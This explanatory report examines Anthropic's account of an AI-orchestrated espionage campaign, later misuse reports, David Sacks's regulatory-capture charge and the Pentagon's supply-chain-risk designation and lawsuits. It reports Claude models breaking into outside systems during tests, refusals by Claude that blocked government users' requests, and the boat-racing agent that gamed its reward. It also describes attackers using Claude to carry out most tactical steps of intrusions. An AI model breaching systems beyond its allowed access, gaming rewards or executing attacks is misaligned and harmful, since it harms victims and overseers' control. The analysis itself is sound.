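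Anthropic is unlikely to have invented its account outright. Graham repeated the main claims under oath, and Anthropic had given its findings to authorities and rival labs that could have contradicted them. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, has also added an entry for the campaign. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry restates Anthropic's account without adding evidence, so it suggests little more than that MITRE took the account seriously.

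### How autonomous, and how new?

The 80 to 90% figure drew the most attention, and it is easy to misread. The full report applies it to "tactical work", meaning the individual steps of an attack, while Anthropic's shorter public post applies it to "the campaign" as a whole. Klein told CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic" and that people did the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. The percentage therefore seems to leave out that work.

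The 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not its success rate. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group treated it as a success rate when he asked, in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), why the model gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when it so often frustrated everyone else. Anthropic never claimed that Claude succeeded that often, and its account of false findings and mostly failed intrusions suggests that the attackers were frustrated too.

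Anthropic also had to correct its post, which originally said that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", so the first version was probably too high by a factor of hundreds. The error matters because the company had cited the speed as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still too fast for someone typing, so it does show automation, but it shows much less about how closely people were directing the model.

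Anthropic and its critics disagree less about the campaign's novelty than the headlines suggested. Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new and that existing defences could already detect their methods. Graham likewise told Congress that the campaign applied known methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new technique. But Anthropic considered it unprecedented for a model to replace so much labour.

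Ars Technica asked how useful that was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether human hackers would have done better. Nobody outside the group can answer this without a comparison. But a low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time, so the campaign could have been worthwhile for the attackers even if human experts would have broken into more of the 30 targets.

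Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a fairer criticism. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but wrote that defenders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have handled. Anthropic has published estimates of the human share of the work, but none of the logs behind them.

### LeCun's charge

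Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the report had a political purpose. After Senator Chris Murphy responded to it by calling for tougher AI regulation, LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to benefit a company they regulate. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, regulated out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation.

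LeCun had his own interest, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models. The November report recommends that companies share information about threats, improve their safeguards and use AI for defence, but it does not propose any new law.

In Congress a month later, however, Graham used the campaign to argue for government testing of models, transparency standards for the largest developers and continued limits on chip exports to China. None of these would ban open models, but Anthropic already favoured policies like them, and the attack helped it make the case. Its interest in these policies is a good reason to want independent evidence of the attack, but doesn't make the attack less likely to have happened.

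### What 832 banned accounts add

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows more about ordinary misuse than two dramatic cases can, although its data also come from Anthropic. It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches what the users did to MITRE's catalogue.

Most of the misuse was preparation for attacks. About two thirds of the users had Claude help them write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. The espionage group, which used Claude for this and much else, was far from typical.

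The study also gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or possible damage. GTG-1002 scored 100, against an average of 46.8. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

That increase is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Possible damage counts towards the score, so a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded. The activities also changed much less than the scores. The typical user employed 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same, with a modest shift towards work inside networks. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of hackers using AI is growing,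 but a selected group of banned accounts can't establish this.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its hacking cases show the range of people involved. The figures for these cases come from Anthropic.

| Label | Who was behind it | Scale | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
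| GTG-20006 | Suspected Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Software for a drone vision system; over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Several operators; one breach exposed data from about 200 organisations | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
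| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data; citizen records from a government agency |
| GTG-50029 | A lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and related organisations | Access to at least 14; about 140,000 records from one platform, including political opinions |

The hacktivist broke into a third of the targets, a much higher success rate than that of the 2025 spies, though political groups and media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies. Anthropic concludes that a sophisticated attack is no longer a sign of a sophisticated attacker. It says AI agents did nearly all the work in one of the ShinyHunters breaches.

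Anthropic is more careful here than it was in 2025. It says that these cases "aren't typical misuse", that people still choose the targets and decide how to profit, and that a human directed every step in several of the most damaging operations. It also describes nine influence operations that used Claude to produce covert propaganda, and says most of their content attracted little or no genuine attention.

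People misused Claude in all these cases. In four other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models themselves broke into outside systems during security tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

The September report addresses some of the earlier complaints. It includes indicators of compromise, and security experts largely applauded it, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Unlike the Chinese case, the Russian one also has independent support. Microsoft had investigated the same activity and linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This supports Anthropic's account of who the hackers were and some of what they did, but the evidence for Claude's role still comes from Anthropic.

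In the report, Anthropic also accuses seven rival Chinese AI labs of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and reached nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this accusation, but the general charge has some outside support, since a US government advisory had accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation earlier that week.

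As Martin observed, Anthropic still gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects, so readers can't tell whether the published cases are most of the serious ones or a small fraction. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, expected some coverage to blame Claude for the attacks without mentioning that the public knew about them only because Anthropic had investigated. He warned that companies would stop sharing such findings unless someone rewarded or required disclosure.

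## Why did David Sacks attack Anthropic in October 2025, and what followed?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture from his post at the White House in October 2025, a month before LeCun made the same accusation. Sacks objected to the company's support for state AI laws and said it was using fear to get them passed. He was right that Anthropic had lobbied for regulation, but mostly wrong about whom it would burden. A far more damaging dispute, over military uses of Claude, came to a head in February 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to national security. Officials other than Sacks led that dispute.

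### What already divided the two sides

Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's "AI and crypto czar", his chief adviser on both subjects. He argued that state regulation would leave companies with a "patchwork" of rules and could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

In 2025 the administration backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic and many other organisations opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company objected because the ban would have stopped the states from acting without putting any federal rule in place. Anthropic then supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with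 Trump administration* that no other major lab supported the law.

Anthropic had irritated the White House in other ways. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and he criticised the administration's handling of chip exports to China. Anthropic's terms for military users also prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that frustration there had been building for months. The government nevertheless used Claude on classified networks, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

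### Clark's essay and a week of replies

Sacks attacked Anthropic in response to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy. On 13 October 2025, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But with AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid".

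Clark argued that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so they can't fully explain or predict what the systems do. His oldest example was a boat-racing game that he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. The AI player earned points for hitting a barrel, so it abandoned the race and kept circling back to the barrel, repeatedly setting itself on fire. Clark thinks language models have the same problem, because their training also rewards something that only roughly matches what people want. He said Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of recognising its own situation than earlier models, though his argument didn't depend on whether the models are really self-aware. He added that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

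His policy proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned behaviour.

Sacks responded on X the next day. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks later accused it of promoting "woke AI" and deliberately presenting itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". He denied a Bloomberg report that his criticism had fuelled federal scrutiny of Anthropic, and pointed out that the White House had just approved the Claude app for government use.

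Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, separately accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in" laws for the entire country.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Sacks replied that Hoffman was a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, who ran the rival lab xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word.

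Amodei's statement of 21 October listed Anthropic's government work, including an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and praised Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly and never named Sacks. He also disputed the charge of political bias, which 404 Media's headline summed up as a promise that the company's AI was "not woke". He cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude 3.5 Sonnet less biased than most major competitors' models. The study is decent evidence against the claim that Claude is unusually slanted, but it doesn't show that Claude is neutral. Amodei conceded that no model is balanced in every reply.

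### Was it regulatory capture?

Anthropic did lobby for AI rules. It publicly supported SB 53, and Amodei had proposed a federal transparency standard. Sacks's claim that it was "principally responsible" for a wave of state laws is much more doubtful. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that senators had plenty of their own reasons to let states regulate AI. The vote doesn't show who was behind the state bills. Lobbying records and the history of each bill could, but Sacks's two-sentence post included no such evidence.

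Sacks's argument about start-ups was weaker. SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was $7 billion at the time of Amodei's statement and $1 billion nine months earlier, both above the threshold. The law therefore applied to Anthropic and exempted almost every start-up, which is the opposite of how a large company would normally use regulation against small ones.

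Sacks's case is stronger when applied to state laws other than SB 53. A start-up that sells across the country may have to follow different rules in many states, and the next state may choose a lower threshold. By helping to defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws, Anthropic left room for all of them, including ones it would never have written. Amodei accepts part of this argument, since he also prefers one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He supported California's law because he thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Researchers could measure how much state laws cost small companies.

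SB 53 may also have given Anthropic a modest advantage over its large rivals. The company already published a safety policy, so a duty to publish one presumably required little extra work, while a competitor that had disclosed less would have more to do. This advantage is a commercial interest, but it has little to do with protecting Anthropic from start-ups.

It is harder to establish whether the fear was sincere. Clark and Amodei wrote about the badly behaved boat more than four years before they founded Anthropic, so the worry predates the company. A sceptic could reply that frightening descriptions of a product advertise its power. Clark also wrote in his essay that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which helps Sacks's case because it suggests Clark had thought about political timing. But people can believe in a danger and still plan how to use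 the alarm it causes.

Clark's fear could be both sincere and exaggerated. The four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests support his view that developers can't fully predict their models. They are much weaker evidence for his remark that the pile of clothes is "coming to life".

Gizmodo also accused Sacks of regulatory capture, because he had made much of his fortune from technology investments and was now advising on the rules for technology companies. Dismissing Anthropic's arguments because of its financial interest would mean dismissing Sacks's and Hoffman's too, so it makes more sense to judge the arguments by what the laws do.

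### The break with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was negotiating with Anthropic to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told the company to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

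Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to use Claude lawfully didn't satisfy him.

The Pentagon believed that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a military planner would understandably object. Anthropic's better answer was that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

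Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are difficult to reconcile, because the second relied on the company being essential to national security.

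Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. In his post, he also mocked "effective altruism", a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. Krishnan had criticised the movement in October. The hostile language was familiar, but Trump and Hegseth gave these orders, not Sacks.

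Michael still seemed to want a deal. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close".

The refusal is the best available evidence on Anthropic's sincerity. The company knew what Hegseth had threatened and turned him down anyway. It later told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this. The refusal makes it harder to believe that the company talks about danger only to make money, though it doesn't prove that Clark's fears about AI are well founded or that every Anthropic policy is disinterested.

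### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the label | A procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's measures | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the label |
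| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Pentagon's motive, in the court's view | Retaliation for criticism | A contract term it considered essential |

The March order was a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo while a case continues. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reported that Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April, and the Ninth Circuit later paused the appeal to wait for the Washington case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights litigation.

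In August Lin made her ruling permanent. The law she applied defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had posted their orders. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what users typed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, but said it couldn't trust the company.

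Lin concluded that the officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. She found that they had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, and held that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on Claude's own behaviour. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The majority decided that the Pentagon had "ample support" for calling this a security risk.

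Lin had given less weight to similar episodes. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In another, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems more natural than the majority's, because a supplier that writes its limits into a contract is very unlike a saboteur. The majority was concerned that the software might not carry out an order in wartime. That is a good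 reason not to buy the software, but a weaker reason for labeling its maker a security risk.

Both rulings on the label can stand because they apply different laws, but the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had not acted because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. If that is correct, this dispute is separate from the one Sacks started. But Amodei told staff, in an internal memo that reached the press, that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported regulation and had not supported Trump.

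For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, but the label that the D.C. Circuit upheld keeps Claude out of military systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and it was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the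 executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, and appeals courts grant few such requests.

### Mythos, Fable and Sacks's later role

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic during the lawsuits. In April 2026 Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports. Lin cited this cooperation as another sign that officials didn't really regard the company as a saboteur.

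The June directive that temporarily took Claude Fable 5 off the market concerned export controls, which limit the technology that companies may provide to foreigners. This was awkward for Anthropic because Amodei had long urged Washington to tighten export controls, although he had meant controls on selling chips to China.

Sacks moved to the President's science council, which advises on policy but cannot ban a supplier. He criticised Anthropic again in August and September 2026.
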